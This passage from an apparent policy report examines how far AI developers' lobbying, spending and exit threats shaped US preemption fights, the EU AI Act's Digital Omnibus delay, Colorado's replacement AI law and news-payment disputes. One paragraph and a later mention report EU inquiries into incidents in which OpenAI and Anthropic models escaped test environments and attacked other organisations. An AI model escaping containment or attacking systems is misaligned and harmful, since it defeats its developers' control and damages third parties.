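By late July the same two sponsors had introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) described it as potentially the first comprehensive national framework for overseeing frontier AI. After the midterms Trahan began to rewrite the bill. Her new version would preempt only state laws that are less strict than the federal one, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If the federal law required an audit every two years,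 for example, Illinois could keep its annual audits. The new version would also expand safety incident reporting and require audits and disclosure when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

As the industry's political spending grew, the main proposals in Congress moved away from what Leading the Future wanted. The group's money may have slowed that shift but did not reverse it.

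Preemption could have blocked rules that California or Illinois had already passed, but it would not have obstructed the policy of the Trump administration, which wanted preemption.

Republicans could still block a strict federal law despite the Democratic victory. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, so 41 senators can stop one, and Republicans will have 44. Trump could also veto a bill that passed. NDTV Profit notes that the access Leading the Future gained by supporting safe incumbents may be more useful for stopping or weakening a bill than it was for passing one. But blocking a federal law would leave in force the state laws that the network set out to replace.

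### Weaker laws in the states

Opponents of AI regulation had more success in the states. In California, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 eleven months before Leading the Future launched. A weaker successor, SB 53, became law in 2025 without the audits SB 1047 would have required.

According to CNBC, New York Governor Kathy Hochul persuaded legislators to weaken the RAISE Act's reporting requirements and reduce its penalties before she signed it, which brought it closer to California's law. Leading the Future then supported the act but continued to oppose Bores, who had backed the tougher version. If fear of harming California's AI industry helped shape SB 53, it may have indirectly weakened New York's law too. Hochul could also have wanted to match California because similar rules in two large states are easier for companies to follow.

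### Possible reasons for the defeats

Public hostility to AI is one plausible reason preemption failed. In the NBC exit poll in November 2026, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and more than half said AI and data centres strongly influenced their choice of candidate. On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, argued that members of Congress now fear these voters more than the industry's money.

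Public opinion explains the earlier defeats less well. Even in 2026, AI ranked only 29th in importance among 39 issues in a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people, Rogelberg reported in June. Most voters were probably not following a clause in a defence bill the previous December, but the groups that organised against it were. This fits Fairfield's finding from Latin America that organised pressure has more effect than media attention.

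Divisions among companies also mattered, at least in the elections. In New York, AI donors spent almost twice as much to support Bores as to defeat him. But the split cannot explain the 99–1 vote, because Public First did not yet exist and Republicans who opposed the moratorium had their own reasons.

Anthropic's proposals also differ from those of many safety advocates. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Under the leaked bill, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic called this wording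 "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

### Why spending is a poor measure of leverage

A company with strong leverage may not need to spend much. If a developer could stop an audit rule by telling the governor it might cancel a data centre, it would have no reason to buy television advertisements. Companies spend most when they expect a close fight or fear losing, so high spending can be a sign of weakness. The $23 million that the two networks spent on Bores is evidence of how much they cared about the race, but not of whether the government could replace GPT or Claude.

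The donors are often not the companies that could withhold a frontier model from a government, either. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI but does not train frontier models, and Brockman's donations were personal. Adding their money to Anthropic's gives a large total, but no single company controls it, and parts of it fund campaigns that oppose each other.

The cryptocurrency industry is a useful comparison because the US government hardly depends on it. The industry's super PAC, Fairshake, put about $200 million into the 2024 elections, and Congress later passed a major law on stablecoins, a type of digital currency. CNBC presents the law as a result of the spending. If that is right, an industry can win legislation with very little structural power. The AI companies' allies lost on preemption even though federal agencies use the companies' systems every day. Weigel suggests the outcomes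 differed partly because few Americans own cryptocurrency, while anger about AI was already widespread.

The best evidence of financial leverage in this fight concerns AI investment rather than campaign spending. In November 2025 David Sacks, Trump's technology adviser, warned that a reversal of AI investment could cause a recession. An official who believes this has a reason to oppose state AI rules even if no company lobbies him. Critics considered Sacks a representative of the technology industry, so he may have got the belief from the companies. The prospect of lost investment did not persuade Congress, which left preemption out of the defence bill the following month.

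## Laws delayed after passage: the EU and Colorado

The European Union and Colorado both passed broad AI laws in 2024 and gave companies about two years to prepare. Both later postponed major parts of those laws, and Colorado replaced its act with a weaker one before the original took effect.

### Two sets of duties in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its requirements start in stages. Most of them concern "high-risk" systems. Some of these stand alone, such as software that helps an employer choose whom to hire or a bank decide who gets a loan. Others are safety components inside products such as lifts and medical devices. The provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, use suitable data and show through an assessment that it meets the Act's requirements before selling it. Companies can carry out most of these assessments themselves, according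 to *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying.

The Act places separate duties on developers of general-purpose models. They must prepare technical documentation, tell companies that build on a model what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, as Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains. If a model poses "systemic" (very large-scale) risks, its developer must also test it for weaknesses and misuse, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattacks.

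A firm that sells a hiring tool therefore has high-risk duties even if it has never trained a model. OpenAI has model duties whether or not employers use GPT to choose staff. We can learn little about the power of frontier developers from a delay to the high-risk duties unless the model duties were delayed too.

### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a bill to amend the AI Act, on 19 November 2025. It wanted to postpone the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems by up to sixteen months. It also wanted to be able to start them sooner, on six months' notice, if it decided that standards or guidance were ready, according to CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules*.

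The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) records that the Council, which represents national governments, settled its position on 13 March 2026. Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March. In late April the two failed to agree on how to treat products that other EU safety laws already cover. They reached a deal on 7 May that set fixed dates instead of the Commission's flexible ones. The amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July, six days before the stand-alone rules would have started.

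The law firm Cooley sets out the old and new dates:

| Duty | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
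| Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The Omnibus weakened the Act as well as delaying it, because some systems may never have to comply. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a stand-alone system already on the market when the high-risk rules start has to comply only if its provider substantially modifies it afterwards. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules indefinitely, whereas under the old timetable it would have had to comply from the day it went on sale. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must all comply by August 2030.

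The Omnibus also made the Act stricter in places. From 2 December 2026, the Act bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The Omnibus also gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, more power over products that a company builds on its own general-purpose models. For these products, the office can carry out inspections and impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). These additions suggest that the EU did not simply give in to technology companies.

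### The rules for frontier developers

The Omnibus did not postpone the main duties of frontier developers. The only deadline it moved for them directly was the one for marking AI-generated content. The Commission had proposed giving existing systems until 2 February 2027 to comply, but Parliament and the Council cut this grace period from six months to four, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

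Developers may still gain indirectly from the high-risk delay, because customers who use their models to build hiring and credit tools may build more of them while the rules are not in force. This gives developers a reason to lobby for the delay, but they still have to meet their own duties.

Much of the detail of those duties is in a code of practice, which the Act lets developers use to show that they comply. Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, chaired the drafting. The Commission received 430 submissions, but Corporate Europe Observatory points out that developers also had workshops with the chairs that other groups could not attend. The experts released a first draft in November 2024, and the EU published the final code on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties began. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

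OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed the code. Meta refused, and Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The code is voluntary, but Meta must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does. If every developer had refused, the Commission would have lost its common standard and had to assess each company's methods separately. Since most of Meta's main rivals signed, its refusal did little damage.

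On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate, 3% would be roughly $2 billion, far more than any fine in the Illinois audit law. If frontier developers had enough leverage to postpone only one part of the AI Act, they would probably have chosen this one.

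The AI Office used its new powers within weeks. In late August it sent two groups of formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One group went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered safety, security and outside testing. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content.

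In October the office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had escaped from test environments and attacked other organisations. Some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models on the market. A Commission official replied that it also applies if a model escapes from testing and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The dispute could go to court, and a ruling in a company's favour would limit the Act independently of the Omnibus.

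Enforcement could also fail because the AI Office is too small. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the new powers began. The amending regulation directs the Commission to give the office adequate staff and money, but leaves the amounts to the normal budget process.

### Unfinished standards

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives two main reasons for postponing the high-risk rules: technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules.

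Standards matter because the Act uses general terms. For example, it requires that the risks left after safety measures be "acceptable", without specifying a level. A standard turns such terms into procedures a company can follow. Once the Commission has approved a standard and published a reference to it, a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the corresponding part of the Act. Without a standard, the company has to work out its own method, which a regulator might reject.

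The Commission asked two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to start work in May 2023 and wanted the results in 2025. By October 2025 the bodies were so far behind that they set up a small group to finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards ready in the last quarter of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The first one, on quality management, appeared only in July 2026, as CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced. The shortage was real, however industry lobbyists used it, because companies would have had only one of the new standards if the high-risk rules had started on 2 August.

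#### Who sits on the standards committee

A shortage of standards could itself be a result of industry influence, because companies help to write them. Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public sources and identified 143 people who claimed to take part in JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC that drafts the AI standards:

| Affiliation | Members identified | Share |
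|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Other | 29 | 20% |

More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms. Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees, Amazon had two, and Google had at least one. The report names nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic.

The European Commission disputed this in its reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It cited a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee. Neither count is reliable. The earlier count leaves out members who don't mention the committee online, and the questionnaire depends on how people described themselves. A consultant whose client is a technology company might answer "independent".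 The Commission admitted that it had no official figures, and the committee's member list doesn't show who employs each expert. In November 2026 the Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission but suggested ways to make the process more transparent.

The best evidence that companies slowed the work concerns ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI that a Microsoft employee had edited. Large technology companies wanted Europe to adopt it for quality management. Other experts objected that it covers an organisation's procedures, whereas the Act is about the safety of products. The Commission agreed that it was unsuitable, partly because it treats risk as risk to the organisation. Corporate Europe Observatory reported that the argument had by then held up work on quality management for more than a year. Some of the experts it interviewed suspected that companies had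 delayed the work on purpose.

The companies were probably trying to get an easier standard, and the delay followed from the dispute. Accepting ISO/IEC 42001 would have given Europe a quality management standard sooner, and companies that already followed it would have had little to change. In a presentation to the Council of the EU, CEN and CENELEC gave other reasons for the delay: the standards were complex and the first of their kind, consensus took time, and many of the experts had never drafted a standard before.

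#### What the Commission could have done

Missing standards made some delay likely even without lobbying, but the European Commission had a way to shorten it. The Act allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies fail to produce standards. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it was concerned about the delay but was not planning to use this power, although it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It valued the consensus that the standards process produces.

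### Lobbying by technology companies and manufacturers

Technology companies had asked for the delay. CCIA, a trade group whose members include Google, Amazon and Meta, wanted the Act to start at least 12 months after guidance, codes or standards became available. Another group, DIGITALEUROPE, asked for at least 12 months after publication of the standards for high-risk systems. Meta wanted the EU to pause implementation and enforcement of the Act. *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026), by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, describes these requests and compares lobbying papers with the Commission's proposals. It also reports that the digital industry's yearly spending on EU lobbying rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million.

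The new date closely matches DIGITALEUROPE's request. The stand-alone rules now start on 2 December 2027, about 12 months after the standards' due date in the last quarter of 2026. But officials might also have decided without any lobbying that companies need a year to apply a new standard.

The failed requests are more informative about frontier developers. Meta did not get the general pause it wanted. Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) reported CCIA's complaint that the Omnibus left unchanged the computing-power threshold the EU uses to identify models with systemic risk. A higher threshold would have freed some models from the strictest duties. The industry also lost part of a concession after the bill left the Commission. Providers who decide that their system is exempt from the high-risk rules must still enter it in a public database.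 DIGITALEUROPE wanted to abolish this registration and the Commission proposed to end it for such providers, but Parliament and the Council kept it in a simpler form.

European manufacturers got more than a delay. Under the final text, AI in machinery must comply with the EU's machinery rules instead of most of the AI Act, and the Commission must add equivalent safety requirements to those rules by August 2028. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the treatment of regulated products held up the April talks. Legislators risked missing the August deadline over an issue that matters to makers of industrial machines but hardly at all to Anthropic.

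Manufacturers and technology companies share lobbyists, so the two are hard to separate completely. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) argues for the pause by citing the importance of AI in European manufacturing, healthcare and energy, but the group's members also include the largest American technology companies. A frontier developer can benefit from this arrangement because a request sounds better to European officials when it comes from European manufacturers.

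### Pressure from the United States

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl describe the delay as a success for a year-long campaign by technology companies and the Trump administration. The Commission had American complaints in mind. Reuters described the proposal as an attempt to cut red tape, head off criticism from Big Tech and make Europe more competitive (Mukherjee and Meijer, 2025).

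The Commission postponed the wrong rules if it wanted to satisfy Washington. The Act's model duties affect American companies most, because most frontier developers are American, and those duties stayed on schedule. The delayed rules also apply to thousands of European firms. Trade pressure may have made the Commission more inclined to deregulate in general, but it had almost no visible effect on the model duties, where its effect should have been strongest.

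Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* reports that, in early December 2026, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the Commission was planning formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, perhaps before the end of the month. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' answers to its questions. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American businesses. If the Commission drops the cases after threats from Washington, that will be much stronger evidence of US pressure than anything in the Omnibus.

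### Colorado's act and its replacement

Colorado's 2024 act resembled the EU's high-risk rules. It covered AI that helps make important decisions about people, in areas such as jobs and loans. It required companies to take care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, such as a landlord's screening software unfairly rejecting disabled applicants. Governor Jared Polis signed the act but publicly asked legislators to revise it, according to LexBlog.

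In a special session in August 2025, legislators moved the act's start date to 30 June 2026. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued, arguing that the act unconstitutionally forced developers to build the state's preferred viewpoints into their products. The US Department of Justice joined the case on xAI's side days later, through its task force on state AI laws. Yellow Scene, a Colorado magazine, reports that this was the first time the federal government had moved to invalidate such a law.

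On 27 April a federal magistrate judge suspended enforcement of the act. The state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, had agreed to the suspension because legislators were already rewriting the law, so the order did not decide whether the act was constitutional. Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it as well, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

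The new law relies mainly on disclosure. If an automated tool materially influences an important decision, the company has to tell the person affected and explain the tool's role. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and the earlier bias audit requirements. For example, a lender that refuses someone a loan will have to disclose that AI was involved, but won't have to check whether the system treats similar applicants fairly.

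#### Who weakened it

Governor Polis had wanted changes for two years before xAI sued. He had also supported the proposed ten-year federal moratorium on state AI laws, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*. The replacement law undid the policy the legislature had adopted in 2024 but gave Polis much of what he had asked for.

Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links the retreat to wider worries about overregulation, citing the federal campaign against state laws and the EU's agreement to delay the AI Act as signs of them. According to Goodwin, these worries led to a bipartisan committee whose report recommended the changes. The EU agreement came too late to have started this process, since Weiser was already citing the rewrite ten days earlier. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 might have encouraged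 opponents of Colorado's act, but there is no evidence that it changed anyone's vote.

The lawsuit probably mattered most because it changed what would happen if legislators failed to agree. Before 27 April, the 2024 act was due to start on 30 June if there was no deal, so anyone who wanted strict rules could refuse a weak compromise. After the order, the state had promised not to enforce the act for the time being, and its supporters lost their best bargaining position. Polis signed the replacement 17 days later. The new text also left out a diversity provision that the Justice Department had challenged, according to Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026). The result might have been the same without the suit, given the governor's views and the broad bipartisan support for the bill.

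An exit threat may also have played a part. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that many people in the technology industry had warned that the 2024 act would cause companies to avoid doing business in Colorado. Hacker and Pierson would expect such a warning to influence a state, but Taft describes a general concern and names no company that planned to leave.

### How much leverage explains

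Weak administration is the best-documented cause of the delay to the EU's high-risk rules. The standards were late, national authorities were not ready, and the Commission declined to write its own specifications. Lobbying is a plausible reason for the length of the delay, and pressure from European industry is a plausible reason for the exemption of machinery. Neither requires technical leverage, because a country can postpone rules on hiring software whether or not it could replace GPT or Claude.

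Financial leverage is harder to rule out. Officials may have feared losing AI investment, although that fear should have led them to protect model developers first, and those developers got only four extra months to mark AI-generated content. The regulation's stated reason for this grace period is to let providers adapt "without disrupting the market". That could reflect a fear that companies would withdraw their image and text generators from Europe, but a short transition is also common when a law changes days before a deadline.

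In Colorado, the frontier developer xAI helped weaken a law, but its power came from the courts and an allied government. It did not need to withhold its model, Grok. Any company affected by the act could have sued, though few could have expected the Justice Department to join them within days. The state's governor was also on xAI's side, so it is difficult to credit the company with the result.

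Nothing in the record of either delay shows a frontier developer threatening to withdraw a model if the rules took effect on time. OpenAI's chief executive had talked about leaving the EU, but that was in 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the AI Act.

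## Threats to leave or to withhold products

In 2023, Sam Altman made a remark about OpenAI leaving the EU and withdrew it within two days. AI developers have made few exit threats in public, so the best evidence of what such threats achieve comes from an older dispute over payments for news, in which Meta carried out its threat twice.

### Australia's attempts to make platforms pay for news

In February 2021 Australia was about to pass the News Media Bargaining Code, which would make Google and Facebook (now Meta) negotiate payments to publishers. If talks failed, a government-appointed arbitrator could set the terms (Khaleej Times, *Australia to make tech companies pay more news outlets for content*, 2026).

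Meta blocked news on Facebook in Australia but kept selling advertising there. After about a week the government agreed to amend the bill, and Meta restored the news. The amendments required the minister to consider a platform's existing deals with publishers before applying the code to it, and to give the platform a month's notice. A platform that signed enough deals could hope to avoid arbitration.

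Publishers did get paid, so the block did not defeat the policy. But in 2024 Meta declined to renew its agreements, and the government had little power to make it renew them, because a platform could escape the code by removing news. By this report's categories, Meta had weakened the policy, although this became obvious only three years after the block.

In August 2026, Australia's Parliament passed the News Bargaining Incentive, which charges large platforms 2.5% of their Australian digital advertising revenue unless they make deals with at least eight news businesses. The charge applies whether or not a platform carries news, according to ChannelNews' *Australia Passes New Law To Make Tech Giants Pay For News*, so a platform cannot avoid it by removing news.

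Suppose a platform earns A$1 billion a year from Australian advertising, of which A$300 million is profit. Under the 2021 code it could drop news and owe nothing, but under the new law it would still owe a charge of A$25 million. The law covers only companies with more than A$250 million in local digital advertising revenue, and shrinking below that level to avoid the charge would lose the platform most of its profit. Deals with publishers are the cheapest option, because the government set the discounts so that deals cost less than the charge.

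The companies won one concession before the vote, persuading the government to base the charge only on digital advertising revenue, according to a report by Australia's public broadcaster ABC cited in FNSI's *Australia, arriva il News Bargaining Incentive* (2026). The law excludes AI platforms (AdNews, *Last minute News Bargaining Incentive tweaks 'a meaningful improvement'*, 2026), so it does not yet show whether the same design would work on a chatbot that summarises the news.

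### Two responses to one Canadian law

Canada's Online News Act of 2023 had the same weakness as Australia's first code. Google at first said it would stop showing Canadian news, according to *Let us see the news, repeal the Online News Act*, an opinion piece in the student newspaper The Muse. It then agreed to pay news organisations $100 million a year. Meta instead blocked news on Facebook and Instagram, and the block was still in force more than three years later, in November 2026 (Murray, 2026, *Canada and Meta are talking again, but Facebook’s news blackout remains*).

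The most likely reason for the difference is that news matters more to Google's product than to Meta's. A search engine is worse at its main job if it cannot show news articles, whereas people visit Facebook for many other reasons. Rachel Curran, Meta's head of public policy in Canada, also told a parliamentary committee that Meta's role differs from Google's and that publishers gain from the clicks Meta sends them.

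The block hurt Canadians more than it hurt Meta. In 2025, 67% of Canadians used Facebook and 41% used Instagram, compared with 18% for TikTok and 17% for X, according to Environics Research figures cited by The Muse. Publishers had no other social network of similar size for reaching their readers.

The Canadian government has since softened its position. In early 2026 the culture minister, Marc Miller, said the government was prepared to be "flexible" about the act in trade talks with the United States, according to Western Standard's *Federal government in discussions with Meta over return of news content*. Meta still refuses to pay for news and would need an exemption to bring it back. In November Curran told Politico that the trade talks would "very likely" resolve the issue. *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act*, a blog post by Heer (2026), said her comment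 looked like a pressure tactic. But an anonymous official gave Politico a similar account two weeks later, and Miller conceded that the act had not worked as quickly as the government had hoped, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act* (2026).

If Canada does exempt Meta, the news block will be only part of the reason. The US government has called the act an obstacle in trade relations, and in 2025, after US pressure, Canada dropped a digital services tax that was unrelated to the block. Unlike a company, its home government can threaten tariffs on a country's other industries.

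This pressure does not always succeed. Britain introduced a 2% tax on the revenue of large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces in 2020, despite American threats of tariffs, and has kept it since. However, according to *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026), the government nearly cut the tax in exchange for lower tariffs, and in August 2026 it was again willing to discuss the tax.

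### OpenAI and the EU's AI Act

On 24 May 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply but would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not. He objected to wording that might class large models such as GPT-4 as high-risk and so subject them to additional safety requirements (Perrigo 2023, *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns*).

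European politicians reacted angrily. Thierry Breton, the European commissioner responsible for the law, said rules protecting citizens "cannot be bargained", and Kim van Sparrentak, a member of the European Parliament who worked on it, said legislators would not let American companies blackmail them. On 26 May Altman wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave.

The threat was hard to believe because leaving would have handed a market of more than 500 million people to Google (The Decoder, 2023). Altman's words can also be read as a statement of fact, since any company has to stop selling a product it cannot make legal.

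OpenAI eventually got much of what it wanted. The final act does not treat a general-purpose model as high-risk by default and puts its developer under separate duties. But OpenAI had already argued for this before Altman spoke, and he told Reuters that week he had heard that the draft would be "pulled back". If he was right, officials were already reconsidering the text. There is therefore little reason to credit the exit threat with the result, although the lobbying around it may have contributed more.

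### OpenAI's restructuring in California

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later wanted to turn its commercial arm into a more conventional company. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets in the state and could have challenged the plan in court. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's leaders had discussed leaving California if the state obstructed the restructuring, on which $19 billion of funding depended (The Decoder, *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal*). OpenAI said it had no plans to leave.

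Moving would have been expensive and might not have helped. Bisnow reported that OpenAI had leased about 800,000 square feet of offices. Bonta's authority also extends to nonprofits from other states that do business or hold charitable assets in California, so moving the head office would not have ended the review. Delaware, where OpenAI is legally incorporated, was conducting its own review.

The two sides signed an agreement on 27 October 2025, which the California Attorney General (2025) published. Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring, and OpenAI accepted these conditions, among others:

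- The nonprofit keeps control of the new company, including the power to appoint and remove its directors.
- A safety committee of the nonprofit can stop the release of a model, even one that meets OpenAI's own risk limits.
- The company publishes a report on its mission at least once a year.
- Both headquarters stay in California, subject to the directors' legal duties, and the nonprofit gives 21 days' notice before agreeing to move either one.

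The last condition still allows OpenAI to leave after three weeks' notice if its directors decide that their duties require it. Even so, in a statement to Fortune (2025), Bonta listed the commitment to stay among the concessions he had won. The location of the head office has little to do with his task, which was to protect charitable assets. The agreement also mentions OpenAI's thousands of jobs and its contribution of more than $1 billion a year to the state's economy.

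This is some of the best available evidence that a frontier developer has financial leverage over a state, but it is only suggestive. An official might accept weaker conditions to keep a company in the state, and EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 organisations, argues that the conditions were too weak. In May 2026 it asked Bonta to reopen the deal, citing new evidence from a lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman, according to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). But nobody has shown which conditions Bonta would have demanded if OpenAI had never discussed leaving. He may also have asked for the commitment because it was easy for OpenAI to give and popular with voters.

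### Playing one jurisdiction against another

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025) describe such disputes in *AI regulation* as a game between governments and companies. In their summary for ProMarket, a government first decides whether to regulate. Companies then comply with the rule or evade it, and the government either enforces it more strictly or tolerates the evasion. Finally, a company can leave the market if compliance is too costly.

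When several countries regulate AI at once, they compete for investment. A company can tell each government that another offers better terms, and so push rules towards its own interests. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold say the French developer Mistral has partly done this in the EU. They expect countries to keep control of the matters they care about most, such as computing infrastructure and training data, and to cooperate selectively on the rest. They warn that rules might converge only because companies have persuaded governments everywhere to do very little.

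Their framework is a simplified model with historical illustrations, so it can't show how often companies succeed, but it clarifies what a company gains by moving. The AI Act applies to some providers outside the EU, which reduces the benefit of moving, although *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) argues that companies can still find ways around the Act.

Companies can also stay in Europe but delay or withhold new products there, which costs less than leaving. ProMarket reports that Meta and Apple have done this with AI models, citing legal uncertainty. In June 2024 Apple said it would hold back its Apple Intelligence features because of the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law. The following month Meta withheld a model that could process images as well as text. Apple brought its features to European iPhones in spring 2025, while the Digital Markets Act was still in force.

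Apple may have delayed the launch for genuine legal reasons, since a company might need months to work out whether a feature is legal, and launching too early could bring a large fine. The delay could also have been a warning to European legislators, because a company can use a real legal problem to turn customers against a law. The eventual launch shows that Apple did not need the law repealed, but not whether it could have launched sooner. Internal legal advice or engineering schedules could answer that, but companies rarely publish either.

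### Data centres paused in 2026

OpenAI announced Stargate UK, a data-centre project with Nvidia and the British company Nscale, during President Trump's state visit in September 2025. On 9 April 2026 it paused the project, saying it would go ahead "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment. One of its concerns was copyright. The British government had recently withdrawn a proposal to let AI developers train on copyrighted work unless the owners opted out, according to Verdict's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK over regulation and energy costs*.

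Much of the evidence suggests that OpenAI paused Stargate UK for financial reasons, although the pause looks like punishment for a government policy. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) reported that the company was cutting its spending plans before a stock market listing. A month before the pause, OpenAI had reportedly dropped the expansion of a data centre in Texas, a decision that cannot have been about British copyright law. ITPro's *OpenAI hits the brakes on Stargate UK infrastructure project* reported that the company was still expanding its research office in London.

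OpenAI also had very little to cancel. It had promised only to "explore" renting up to 8,000 of Nvidia's chips in early 2026, and perhaps 31,000 later. According to Computer Weekly's *OpenAI 'pauses' Stargate UK*, when OpenAI paused the project, nobody had applied for planning permission to expand Cobalt Park, the one site the partners had named. The Guardian later found that OpenAI had apparently never visited a key site before announcing the project (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds*).

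Bill McCluggage, a former deputy chief information officer of the British government, told Computer Weekly that OpenAI's concerns about copyright and energy were real but probably not its only reasons for the pause, which might also be a way to press for clearer government support. If a company has already decided to save money by pausing a project, it loses nothing by blaming a rule it dislikes, and the government may offer something to win the project back.

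Companies have paused or dropped other projects without making a policy demand. Microsoft reportedly ended its contract for a planned supercomputer in Essex in October 2026, amid delays in connecting the site to the grid (IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Reportedly Pulls the Plug on UK Supercomputer Unveiled During Trump's Visit* (2026)). The data-centre company Crusoe "paused" a project in Wyoming after potential customers, including Google, worried about its cost and construction time, according to TechRadar's *Crusoe claimed it “paused” a plan to build a Wyoming data center*. Counting every paused data centre as a threat to leave would greatly exaggerate the industry's leverage.

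A threat to cancel a data centre has no force against officials whose voters want it cancelled, though it might worry a national government that is counting on the investment. Some state and local governments in the United States have paused these projects themselves. New York paused the construction of AI data centres in July 2026, and federal politicians objected that this would help China (Bennett (2026), *New York's AI data center pause sparks warnings US could lose ground*). Tulsa's city council also imposed a moratorium, according to Tom's Hardware's *Local political revolts threaten to derail US data center projects*.

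### Comparing the cases

| Case | What the firm wanted | What it did | What it stood to lose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Australia, 2021 | No compulsory payments for news | Blocked news for about a week | Some use of Facebook | Government amended the code; Meta paid until its deals ran out |
| Google, Canada, 2023 | Lower or no payments | Said it would drop Canadian news | A complete search service | Agreed to pay $100 million a year |
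| Meta, Canada, since 2023 | Exemption from payments | Blocked news | Some use of Facebook and Instagram | Pays nothing; talks continue |
| OpenAI, EU, 2023 | Models outside the high-risk category | Said it might cease operating | A market of 500 million people | Withdrew the remark in two days; later got separate rules |
| OpenAI, California, 2025 | Approval of its restructuring | Reportedly discussed leaving | Offices, staff and possibly $19 billion in funding | State approved with conditions; OpenAI stayed |
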